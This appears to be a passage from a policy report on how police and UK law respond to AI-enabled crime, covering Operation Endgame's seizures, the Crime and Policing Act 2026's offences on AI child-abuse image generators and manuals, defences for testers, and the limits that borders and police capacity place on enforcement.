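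Police can also take money that sellers have already earned. In June 2026, an international campaign called Operation Endgame targeted three services that rent out malware. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Opération Endgame*, reports that the authorities froze €41 million in cryptocurrency, took hundreds of servers offline and recovered 27 million stolen logins. Fadilpašić (2026), in *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*, gives the same number of logins and names the services as SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. Frozen money can't pay for new servers or staff, and the owners of the stolen logins can change their passwords.

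Small AI resellers may not hold enough money to justify an operation to seize it. Kriminal's published usage suggested only about $1,840 in message fees. For sellers like this, stopping new payments probably matters more than seizing past ones. Neither measure helps with someone who makes sexual images at home and gives them away.

### Offences aimed at tools and instructions

Most criminal law applies to what people do with a technique. For child abuse, Britain also has offences that cover the tools and the instructions. Parliament finished work on them when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page for the Act.

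| Target | What the law covers | Maximum sentence the government announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Possessing, creating or distributing an AI tool designed to make child abuse images | 5 years |
| Manuals | Possessing instructions for abusing children, now including the use of AI to make images | 3 years |
| Moderators and administrators | Helping to run an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse | 10 years |

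The 2015 manuals offence didn't cover guidance on making "pseudo-photographs", the legal term for artificial images that look like photographs. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the Act extends the offence to guidance on making these and other prohibited images. Someone who keeps such a guide can therefore break the law without making any images.

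Sources disagree about when the image-generator offence starts. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June 2026 as the start date for the whole Act. But *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools* (Dave, 2026) explains that the government will bring different parts into force on different dates. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, on image generators, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, though the website warns that it may lag behind orders bringing a section into force. 29 June is exactly two months after Royal Assent, a common starting date for some parts of an Act, so the law firm may have applied it too widely.

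There are therefore no convictions by which to judge section 72. Prosecutors could already act against people who made the images. In October 2024, a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included making and selling AI-generated abuse images based on photographs of real children. The new offence would let police act earlier, when they find the tool but no images.

The word "designed" matters because a general-purpose image generator can also produce illegal images if its guardrails fail. An offence covering every tool that people could misuse would criminalise millions of ordinary users. A model retrained on abuse material is a much clearer target. The narrower wording doesn't cover someone who misuses an ordinary model, but the laws on images and manuals may still apply.

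### Research and free expression

Testing whether a model can make abuse images may itself involve illegal material. The factsheet describes defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and a power for ministers to let other organisations possess image generators for purposes such as testing. This protects approved testers, but an independent researcher who finds a dangerous model can't assume the exemption applies. How well the exemption works will depend on how quickly the government approves testers and whether it approves small groups as well as large companies.

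Banning instructions is harder to justify, because someone can break the law just by keeping a document. The case for a ban is strongest for child abuse manuals, since hardly anyone has a good reason to own one. The 2015 offence includes a defence for those who do, such as investigators.

A similar ban on jailbreak guides would be much harder to justify, since testers and developers use them too. Journalists also need to describe methods of fraud, and victims need to recognise them. British fraud and hacking laws already deal with this by making guilt depend on purpose. The Fraud Act 2006, for instance, makes it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, which can include a computer file. A prosecutor has to show more than that the defendant had read how a scam works. This makes convictions harder but allows research and ordinary curiosity.

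### Borders and police time

A national law reaches only some of the people who spread a technique. Police could seize so many booter domains at once in December 2022 partly because 43 of the 49 were registered in the United States. By May 2023 the American share had fallen from 88 to 69 per cent, which suggests that some operators had begun to move elsewhere. Domain seizures also don't work against sellers on Tor, who have no ordinary domain to seize.

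Investigators' time is also limited. The 75,000 warnings in April 2026 accompanied only 25 search warrants and four arrests. By that standard, even the 89 Dread accounts active in every later stage of fraud would be a large caseload. Police can warn many booter customers because a seized database often identifies them. To do the same for AI misuse, they would first need a comparable list of users, and the developer of a hosted model or the seller of a criminal chatbot is much more likely to have one than a forum where people swap files.
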